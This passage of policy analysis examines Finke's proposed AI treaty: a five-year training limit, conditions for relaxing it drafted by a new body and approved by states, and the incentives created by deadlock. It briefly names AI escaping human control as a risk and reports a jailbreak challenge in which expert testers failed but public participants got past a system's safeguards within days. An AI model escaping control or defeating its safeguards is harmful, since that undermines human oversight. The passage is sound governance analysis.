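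Finke would therefore let the states postpone the question. The limits would apply for five years, and a new organisation would use that time to write the conditions for relaxing them. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The states would then have to agree to them. If they failed to, they could agree to extend the limits by two years, or end them. A state could also withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

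This separates the right to draft from the right to approve. Finke wants the states to approve the conditions because states will differ in how much they fear AI, and an organisation acting alone might be too lax for some and too strict for others. The five years would also give the organisation time to see how safety research develops under the limits.

The organisation would still find it hard to design tests. For example, a condition might require that a model's safeguards withstand attack. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers spent a combined 3,000 hours on one system, and none of them got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. Whether the safeguards met the condition would therefore have depended on which of the two tests it used.

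Deadlock under Finke's plan would also favour governments that want the limits gone. Extending the limits requires agreement, so they appear to end if the states agree on nothing, and a government eager to resume training could reject every set of conditions and wait. Extending the limits automatically would give the same advantage to a government that wanted a permanent ban. Finke suggests that if unanimity looks unlikely, the treaty could name a smaller group of signatories whose agreement is enough. Choosing that group would itself be difficult. If it consisted of the United States and China, each could veto the relaxation conditions, just as each can veto the thresholds under the MIRI draft.
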